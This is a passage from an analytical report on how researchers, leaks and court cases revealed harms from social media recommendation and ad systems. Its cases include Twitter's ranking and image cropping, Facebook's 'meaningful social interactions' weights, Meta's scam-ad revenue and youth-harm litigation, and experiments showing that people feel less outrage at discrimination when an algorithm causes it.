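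The experiment shows that ranking benefited the right more, but not why. The ranking algorithm may have responded to differences in how parties tweet. The true effect is probably larger than the measured one, since people in the holdout group still saw posts that others had found and shared through the ranked feed.

Twitter had used comparisons with this group to improve its ranking, so it could have compared parties as early as 2016. It published its comparison of parties, which no outsider could have made, in October 2021.

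### What people engage with and what they say they want

Unranked feeds are also a useful baseline for outside researchers. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared ranked and unranked feeds for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person all the tweets in random order and asked about each one. The table gives the effect of ranking in standard deviations (SD). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

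| Users' judgment of the tweets | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels better about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. In this study, users valued the tweets it chose barely more than the newest tweets, and valued its political choices less. This is direct evidence from a deployed system that time on the site was a poor proxy for what users valued, which the simulations could not provide.

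The researchers also re-sorted each person's tweets by whether the person wanted more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking tweets by what people say they want would therefore fix some of the harm but might strengthen political bubbles. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of those came from the engagement ranking.

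Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets at one moment. Researchers have to alter a feed for weeks to find out whether it changes people's attitudes.

### The 2020 election trials

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on a set of such trials. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't measurably change.

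In another trial, the researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that these people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their attitudes again did not change. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reports that attitudes also did not change in a further trial, which reduced posts from like-minded sources.

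Many readers took the trials as clearing Facebook's algorithm, especially since it had shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the trial had not tested the usual algorithm. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December. Around the election on 3 November, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. People in the control group therefore spent more than half the trial with a feed that contained less untrustworthy content than usual, and Guess and colleagues did not report the changes.

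Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. The trial had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. The possible effect on that result can be roughly estimated by setting the chronological feed's share at 100, which makes the algorithmic feed's share 59.1. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the trial, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 ÷ 0.76). It would still have been lower than the chronological feed's share, but by 22% instead of 41%.

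Even that probably overstates the correction, since the changes covered only part of the trial. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden some of the effect of Meta's changes. Guess and colleagues had reasonably cautioned that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not tell from this that Facebook's own algorithm changed halfway through the trial. The objection weakens the claim that Facebook's normal feed protects people from misinformation. It has less force against the finding on attitudes, which would need a separate explanation.

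### Switching a feed on is not the reverse of switching it off

A trial on X has since suggested one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let users choose their feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. About a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed, so the trial could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

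| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the investigations into Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were, although the group that could switch it off was three times as large. Switching it on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on a combined index of political attitudes. As in the Meta trials, neither change affected how people felt about the two parties.

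The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in their chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo the change in whom people follow, so a trial that only turns it off won't detect this effect.

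If that is right, the Meta trials measured whether removing the algorithm reverses its effects, not whether it had any. Such trials would miss any harm that persists after the algorithm is removed. But the explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who hadn't, and the researchers could adjust for traits such as age and education but not for personality. A conservative shift isn't a harm in itself, but it matters here because users hadn't asked for it and the standard experiment couldn't detect it.

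Swapping one whole feed for another also can't show which posts are responsible for an effect. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of particular posts, using a browser extension that moved them up or down X's feed. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, the extension increased or reduced 1,256 users' exposure to posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Their feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer with fewer such posts and colder with more. So changing how many of these posts people see can affect polarization, even though replacing the whole feed had no detectable effect on it.

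### Twitter's image cropping

Users found the pattern in another Twitter system. In 2018 the company began using software to crop large photos for previews. As a proxy for what mattered in a picture, the software used records of eye movements to predict where people would look first, and it centred the crop there.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white university employee in Canada, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter and noticed that the preview showed only him. Other users tested the previews with tall images that had a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. In the most famous test, the previews kept showing Senator Mitch McConnell instead of Barack Obama. Twitter replied that its tests before launch had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it clearly needed to do more analysis.

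In May 2021 Twitter published a larger test. Its researchers joined photos of two people from different groups and recorded which face the software chose. Compared with an even split, the software favoured women over men by 8%, white people over Black people by 4%, white women over Black women by 7% and white men over Black men by 2%. The researchers also checked a complaint that the software cropped to women's bodies. It chose something other than the head in about 3% of pictures, for both men and women. Twitter stopped cropping ordinary photos on its phone apps that month.

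The public therefore took more than two years to detect the bias, although anyone with two photographs could have run the test. One reason may be that the bias was small. If the system favours white faces in 54% of pairs, a tester needs about 600 pairs to distinguish the result clearly from chance. A user who posts only a handful can easily see bias in a fair system or miss it in a biased one. The viral examples exaggerated the racial bias, making it look nearly absolute, but they prompted the company to measure a real bias that its earlier tests had missed.

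### Why some alarms were overstated and other harms missed

Reporters could find individuals who seemed to fit the rabbit hole story. To judge how common such cases were, researchers needed to know what everyone else saw and what the same people would have watched anyway, and collecting that evidence took until about 2023. Hardly anyone in this dispute presumed the algorithm was neutral, and many critics presumed it was not, but neither assumption could replace these comparisons.

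Harms that are small for each person produce no such stories. No Twitter user could have noticed that ranked tweets were 0.47 SD angrier than unranked ones, or that one party's reach had grown more than another's. Researchers also paid less attention to recommenders than to search engines. Of the 62 audits that Bandy reviewed in 2021, 25 concerned search engines and only eight concerned recommenders, and they included little about Twitter or TikTok. Presumed neutrality may explain the delay in the holdout group's results, because Twitter had the data and the comparison was simple. But the company also had reasons not to publish a finding that would anger half the politicians on its platform, and the paper doesn't report when anyone at Twitter first looked at the results.

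### Why an audit expires

An audit describes a system at the time of the test. The operator later retrains and adjusts the system, and the people who post adapt to whatever the feed rewards, so the results can become outdated even if no one made a mistake.

Facebook's treatment of news shows how large the changes can be. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed more than five million posts by 40 news organisations. Users' reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to other pages rose. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in the algorithm, since neither the supply of news nor interest in it fell by a similar amount. Low-quality sources lost the most, and they were among those that gained most when Facebook reversed course in 2025. An audit of misinformation on Facebook done before either change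 would have been a poor guide to the platform afterwards.

Careful planning doesn't protect an experiment from changes to the platform's algorithm. Guess and colleagues registered their design in advance, but as Bagchi and colleagues point out, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew about a study could even improve its feed while the study ran. There is no evidence that Meta did this in 2020, and it had another obvious reason for its emergency measures, but an outsider would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

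The remedy is to keep measuring, and Haroon and colleagues set up a website to publish the daily recommendations that YouTube gives to left-wing, moderate and right-wing simulated accounts. A permanent holdout group like Twitter's works better because it compares real users, but only the operator can create one. Researchers who rely on a platform's data may later be unable to repeat their work. By September 2024, Facebook had gone two years without updating the dataset behind Bagchi and colleagues' analysis, so they couldn't check what Facebook's feed was doing before that year's election.

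## Leaked documents and court records: what insiders knew before the public did

An audit can show what a feed does, but seldom when the people who run it learned what it was doing. Memos, emails and testimony can often date that knowledge to the month or day. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. Reporters and state attorneys general have since obtained more documents from the company, now called Meta.

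Leakers and lawyers choose documents that support their case, so warnings that came true are more likely to be quoted than warnings that didn't. There is also no memo to leak when everyone assumed the system was fair and nobody looked for harm. Leaked documents can therefore prove that staff noticed some harms early and that the company neither fixed nor disclosed them, but they can't show how common such cases are compared with harms that nobody noticed.

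### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the company feared they might eventually leave. That November the team behind the News Feed, Facebook's main feed, adopted a new objective, "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 on how the team had set the weight of each interaction in just over a month. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, as was a reshare without text. A "significant" comment, with at least about five different words, was worth 30. Facebook then ranked posts in the feed to encourage as many points as possible.

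Post A: 100 likes × 1 = 100

Post B: (10 angry reactions × 5) + (5 long comments × 30) = 200

Post B scores higher with 15 responses than Post A does with 100, whether the comments are congratulations or insults. Facebook also multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. If Post A's likes came from friends at full value and Post B's responses came from strangers, Post B would score only 60, less than Post A. But when strangers respond to both posts, as they often do on a publisher's page, both scores shrink by the same proportion and Post B still scores higher.

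Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice when he announced it in January 2018. He cited research that passively consuming content was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found that the company also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement, a motive it publicised less. The two motives don't conflict. An employee explained in an internal training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

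#### Whether Facebook tested the change

In its defence, Facebook says that "a significant amount of internal and external research" led to MSI and that it tested several versions before launch. The documents support this. The company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would write. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had then tried the formula at various strengths in three tests on a subset of users.

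This research asked whether people valued a comment more than a like, and whether comments encouraged them to post. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, pointed out that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of the posts or comments. The formula could therefore pass this test even if most of the new comments were angry.

The team should have been concerned by the finding that many users put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The final weights still gave 30 points to a reshare with enough text. Facebook's researchers later wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

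#### From the first warning to publication

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2017 | An employee warns that the weight on reactions may favour controversial posts |
| January 2018 | Facebook announces MSI ranking |
| Summer 2018 | Many users tell Facebook in surveys that their feeds have got worse |
| November 2018 | A researcher finds that posts with more negative comments get more clicks |
| 2019 | Data scientists confirm that posts drawing angry reactions are more likely to contain misinformation |
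| April 2020 | Zuckerberg says he won't launch a broad fix that materially reduces MSI |
| September 2020 | Facebook tells staff that an angry reaction will soon count for nothing |
| September and October 2021 | Newspapers publish the documents |

In April 2018, three months after the launch, the company found that MSI was reducing its number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it used a different mix, with more video. Users also complained about the quality of their feeds that summer, but no comparable correction followed. Commercial incentives seem to explain the difference, since the company noticed both problems within months and fixed the one that lost it users. But a fall in daily users is also much easier to measure than a fall in the quality of public debate.

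Outsiders supplied some of the evidence. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that MSI "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people say, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If half of those comments were long enough to count as significant, they counted the same as 240,000 likes, before any adjustment for strangers. Peretti had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own analysis in November found a link between negative comments and clicks, first at BuzzFeed and then across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

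Political parties adapted too. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80%, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own conduct. Still, nobody at Facebook had asked for negative campaigning. The parties turned to it because it raised their scores, so it was an emergent strategy involving both people and software.

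#### The angry reaction

The earliest warning concerned the extra weight Facebook gave to emoji reactions. Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* reprints an exchange from the Washington Post in which an employee wrote that favouring controversial posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague answered, "It's possible." The warning probably dates from around 2017, since Nieman Lab (2021) quotes an employee asking what the heavier weight "will" do and reports that Facebook boosted such posts for three years. It remained a hypothesis until the company's data scientists confirmed it in 2019.

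In 2020, Facebook decided to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, having already lowered it from 5 points to 1.5. According to a document from that July, staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". The company told employees in September that the change would come around 1 October. Afterwards, according to Nieman Lab, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. A trial in 2019 might have shown that the change would not reduce user activity.

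The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the press coverage because all the reactions had the same weight and people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so for every 5 points from anger, 125 to 150 came from love. This is a fair criticism of the headline of Merrill and Oremus's (2021) Washington Post article, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, which could suggest that Facebook had singled out anger for a reward. But the harm depends on which posts the extra points lifted, not on the total number of points, and the 2019 analysis found that posts provoking anger were disproportionately bad.

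The angry emoji was only part of the problem. Even if it had earned zero points and everything else had stayed the same, Post B would still have scored 150 and beaten Post A, because most of Post B's points came from comments.

Facebook's safeguards could fail for a similar reason. When its software judged that a post was bad, it could demote the post by halving its score. That was enough to push an ordinary post far down the feed, but according to Nieman Lab, a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after halving. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

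In the spring of 2020 Facebook reduced the weight on predicted reshares and comments further down a chain of sharing, but only for posts about civic matters and health. Early tests had shown that this limited the spread of false content. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to a colleague's memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions", was the metric the proposal was meant to correct. Facebook was by then judging such proposals by their effect on the same metric, so a fix that worked by removing angry comments would look like a loss.

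If the harm began with the launch in January 2018, insiders took about six months to detect it and the public took about three years and eight months. The public delay is shorter if partial evidence counts. Nieman Lab mentions an outside report from 2019 that found the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Outsiders could see this pattern because Facebook displayed the reactions, but they couldn't see the weights or know that the company's own staff agreed with them.

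Facebook employees had claimed that the company's ranking rewarded publishers and parties for producing angrier posts. Facebook didn't address that claim in 2021, when it replied more broadly that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions". That reply is true, and randomised trials during the 2020 election found no measurable effect of the feed on political attitudes.

### A ranking fault that set off alarms

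Facebook noticed another failure almost as soon as it had any effect. The company demotes posts from accounts that have repeatedly spread misinformation. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), a software bug introduced in 2019 had no noticeable impact until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the feed. The system was giving posts from these accounts up to 30% more views instead of demoting them. The engineers couldn't find the cause, and the surge faded and returned several times before they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022.

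During this period the system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. An internal report called the episode a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed as many as half of all News Feed views to potential risks. The safeguard may have been unreliable for that share of views, which doesn't mean that half the posts people saw were harmful. Meta confirmed the bug but said its effects were "small, temporary increases to internal metrics" on five occasions. According to TechHQ, a spokesman told reporters that The Verge had "vastly overstated" it. Outsiders had no data to determine how large the problem was.

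The dates are less disputed. Engineers knew almost immediately in October 2021 that something was wrong, and the public found out between five and six months later. The engineers spent the five months before the repair diagnosing the problem.

The bug was a malfunction, so it appeared as a sudden jump in a figure engineers were already tracking. MSI caused harm while the main objective was improving. In both cases, the public found out only through a leak. "How would we even know?" asked Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, about such faults.

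### Fraudulent ads that Meta had counted

Reuters' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, published in November 2025, draws on documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions created between 2021 and 2025. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads every day. Meta told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads, but it declined to give a corrected figure.

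#### How personalisation finds repeat victims

According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's delivery system is meant to match ads to people's interests. Reuters does not say how many more. The auction that skews job ads can also produce this effect, because an ad is worth more when the platform expects the user to click.

Suppose a scam ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of zero, and the best rival ad is worth 0.25. For most users, the platform predicts a 1% chance of a click, so the scam ad is worth 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 and loses. For someone who clicked on a similar ad last week, the platform predicts a 4% chance, so the scam ad is worth 0.40 and wins. Ranking by predicted clicks therefore picks out people who are easy to deceive, even though nobody designed the system to do this.

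Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. In 2024 it began charging likely scammers below that threshold more to win an ad auction. Meta says tests showed a decline in scam reports and a slight fall in ad revenue, so the penalty probably reduced scams overall. But the penalty may have protected repeat victims least. If it lowers the ad's value in the example by 0.10, the ad still wins for the person with a 4% predicted click rate, with a value of 0.30, but loses for someone with a 3% rate, for whom it would have won before.

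#### What Meta did with the figures

Meta's staff knew about scam ads by 2022 at the latest. Documents from that year describe the ads as a "low severity" problem and note a "lack of investment" in automated detection. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The staff hoped to reduce that to 75%.

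According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam ads, according to another document. The permitted loss was therefore about 4% of the income from that category alone, and it had to cover legitimate ads blocked by mistake. Meta says the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

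A crackdown on banned ads from Chinese companies suggests that Meta could have done more. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the news agency's later reports, including one on Chinese companies that advertise to users abroad. Meta had measured the share of its Chinese revenue that came from banned ads, and in the second half of 2024 a dedicated team cut it from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. A late 2024 document connects the pause in the team's work to a "follow-up from Zuck". Meta replied that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

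The documents also describe how Meta tried to manage what regulators would find. In 2024, staff realised that Japanese regulators were using Meta's public, searchable Ad Library to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the scams that appeared. One aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, the searches had returned no scam ads for four days, and Japan did not impose the advertiser checks that Meta had feared. Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

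Meta correctly argues that the work reduced fraud, because ads deleted from the library also disappear from its platforms. But the deletions make the library useless as a measure of fraud. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches return 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the regulators see a fall of 100% when the true fall is 5%.

Victims knew about the fraud on Meta's platforms before the leak, and a British regulator had found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. But outsiders didn't know how much the company expected to earn from scams, or that it had compared this income with the likely fines. A delay of this kind has little to do with the presumed neutrality of algorithms.

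### Research on young users, and the trials that followed

In 2021 newspapers, beginning with the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially among girls. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general then investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), the states accused the company of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. When the case reached trial in August 2026, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company put profits above safety. He said it designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even when this damaged their well-being.

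These reports indicate that Meta knew of the danger by 2021, but they reveal much less about its competitors. TikTok and Snap settled before the first trial, which concerned one young woman's injuries, so the jury didn't decide what either company knew. The jury did find YouTube negligent, but a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, even if it has no internal research showing the danger.

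#### Two verdicts in two days

Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the first two verdicts came on 24 and 25 March 2026. In a suit brought by the state of New Mexico, the jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety and set a penalty of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her injuries, awarded $3 million in damages, and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Her lawyers had focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay to get around Section 230.

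The trial judge refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of an appeal in July, and YouTube said it would do the same, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta argues that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The verdict doesn't really contradict this, since a substantial factor need not be the only cause, and a finding about one person can't establish how many others the platforms have harmed.

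#### The dispute about addiction

Some researchers think "addiction" is the wrong word for what most young users experience. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a Brown University clinical psychologist who studies technology and young people. She says psychologists have no clear diagnostic test for social media addiction. Supporters of the term point to loss of control, withdrawal-like symptoms, and continued use despite harm. Sceptics answer that the evidence relies on self-reports, that researchers haven't replicated important findings, and that many heavy users suffer no serious impairment unless they already had other problems. Nesi accepts that the word may fit a small number of people who can't stop despite significant impairment, but not the vast majority.

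Techdirt opposes the lawsuits and concludes that their scientific basis is wrong. Nesi's own argument is more favourable to the plaintiffs. She thinks reserving the word "addiction" for the worst cases strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable, because calling every user an addict draws attention away from how the products work.

Harm that falls on a few people is also hard to find in averages. Suppose 20 teenagers in a group of 1,000 each lose 10 points on a 100-point scale of well-being, and the others are unaffected. The average falls by only 0.2 points, which most studies would miss. A negligible average effect therefore can't rule out such harm, though this doesn't show that the platforms caused it. A company able to identify its heaviest users would be in a much better position to look for it. The scientific dispute also doesn't settle a separate charge in these cases,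 that Meta misled the public about what its own research had found.

#### Remedies and the settlement

In early August 2026, a New Mexico judge added $567 million to the jury's penalty against Meta to address the harm to the state's young people. The judge compared the company to a polluting factory and ordered changes, including limits on young users' time and on push notifications. Meta had already said it would appeal the jury's verdict.

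On 26 August, in the second week of the 29 states' trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Meta must pay the states $12.19 billion over ten years.
- The total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and make their own payments. A separate agreement with Texas is worth up to $1 billion.
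- Meta must restrict how long young people can scroll, block its apps at night by default, mute notifications during school hours and improve its checks on users' ages.
- An independent auditor will oversee compliance and report findings to the states.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. The judge approved the deal the same day, after questioning lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The deal resolved claims by 47 states, but thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts against Meta and other platforms were still pending.

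The trial ended early, so the jury never decided what Meta knew or when, and Zuckerberg, whom the states' lawyers had expected to call, didn't testify. The settlement came five years after the first newspaper reports. Secrecy and presumed neutrality may explain some of the delay before 2021, but they can't explain those five years, when the allegation was public and the parties were arguing about proof and responsibility.

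In another New Mexico case, about what Facebook had told its users, a court did rule on what Meta's employees had known. In September 2026 a jury found that the company had lied on 26 occasions about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside apps. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that in October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The judge found that Facebook, in statements spanning more than 11 years, had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them.

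The state's attorney general expects an appeal. Meta argued that a huge fine would be unconstitutional, and that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen the statements, relied on them or suffered because of them. Neither argument addresses whether employees had warned the company.

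## Surveys, experiments and court rulings on trust in algorithms

Leaked memos can prove that somebody knew about a harm, but they seldom record a belief that nobody thought to question. Researchers have to use surveys or experiments to find out whether people presumed that algorithms were neutral, and whether this made them less watchful. American judges have also had to consider whether recommendation systems are neutral, and their rulings affect how much evidence becomes public.

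### What people told pollsters

In early 2012, the Pew Research Center asked people who used search engines whether these were a fair and unbiased source of information, and 66% said yes. Few of them could have tested this. By then, the European Commission had been investigating Google's treatment of rival shopping sites for over a year.

Other people didn't know that a ranking system existed. In a study published in 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users everything their friends had posted alongside the posts Facebook had selected for them. Of the 40, 25 hadn't known that Facebook left anything out, and some had blamed their friends for the missing posts. The group was too small to represent all Facebook users, but the study shows how people can fail to suspect a ranking system without believing that it is fair.

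By 2018 most Americans were sceptical, at least in the abstract. Pew found that 58% thought computer programs would always reflect their designers' biases, while 40% thought programs could make decisions without human bias. The two surveys asked about different things, so they don't show that trust fell from 66% to 40%. The answers also varied by race. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) reports that 45% of Black respondents considered financial algorithms unfair, compared with 25% of white respondents. For algorithms used in criminal justice, the figures were 61% and 49%.

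People's answers also depend on what they have just been thinking about. In a study described in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, researchers asked people how likely they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters. Those who considered human recruiters first saw AI as less of a problem. Vendors of hiring tools often put customers in the same frame of mind by presenting their software as a cure for human prejudice.

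Distrust doesn't necessarily make people check an algorithm's output. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025, and found that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Opinion polls therefore can't determine whether a belief in neutrality weakens scrutiny, so researchers have to test this with experiments.

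### The same disparity from a person and from a program

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight main studies of how people react to discrimination in hiring. In the basic version, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An outside audit had traced the problem to the first stage of screening, which rated each application from one to five stars and systematically gave women fewer. Half the participants read that a human resources specialist had awarded the stars, and half that a self-learning program had, with the rest of the story unchanged.

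The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three rows come from a study with 230 Americans, the fourth from one with 770, and the last from one with 225 men in the United States and Canada. The effect size is the difference between averages, measured in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | Program | Human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener discriminated | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
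| The screener was objective | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| Prejudice motivated the screener | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

Participants rated the program 80 out of 100 for discrimination and only near the middle of the scale for objectivity. But they saw it as much more objective than a person who had done the same thing.

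The difference in outrage wasn't statistically significant among the first 240 people, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and continued until they had about 800. Adding participants after a nonsignificant result can produce false positives, but five further studies also found less outrage at algorithms. The effect sizes ranged from 0.26, in a sample of about 1,500 people designed to resemble the British population, to 0.80, in a small study of racial discrimination.

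#### Why motive matters

Bigman and colleagues argue that people judge discrimination partly by its motive. A recruiter who marks women down may dislike them, whereas a program doesn't seem capable of dislike. In the study of 770 people, the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much prejudice each participant perceived. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, since outrage might also lead people to perceive more prejudice.

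A further study therefore varied the apparent motive. Some participants read that the program came from a company run by men and known for hostility to women, while others read that it came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 in the first group and 4.96 in the second, although the program did the same thing in both stories. When participants were told nothing about the programmers, outrage averaged 5.52, compared with 5.85 for a human recruiter. The reputation of the program's makers thus mattered more than whether the recruiter was a person or a program, though participants may simply have disliked the sexist company. When the researchers instead described the program as humanlike, participants attributed more prejudice to it but were no more outraged.

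*Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) also reports that people were less likely to see bias in a racial or gender disparity when it came from an algorithm, but explains this differently. Bonezzi and Ostinelli propose that people believe algorithms treat everyone equally because they ignore individual characteristics and apply the same rules to everyone. The two explanations rest on different ordinary meanings of "neutral", the first that nobody intended a bias and the second that the same rule applies to all. The apprenticeship website was neutral in both senses but still favoured men.

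People who think the procedure was impartial may conclude that the disparity reflects a real difference between the groups. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that this perception led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing to act against possible discrimination. Bigman and colleagues found no such effect when they asked participants whether men are statistically better than women at maths. Agreement averaged about 20 out of 100 whether a program or a person had discriminated.

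Later work supports the idea that perceived motives matter. In seven studies with 1,757 participants, Li et al. found that people saw identical decisions as less discriminatory when AI made them, because they viewed AI as neutral and human decision-makers as selfish or malicious. According to the University of Southern California's Marshall School of Business, consumers are also more tolerant of prices based on demographic information when an algorithm sets them, partly because the company's intentions seem less exploitative. They show no such preference when prices only vary over time.

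#### Whether less outrage means less pressure

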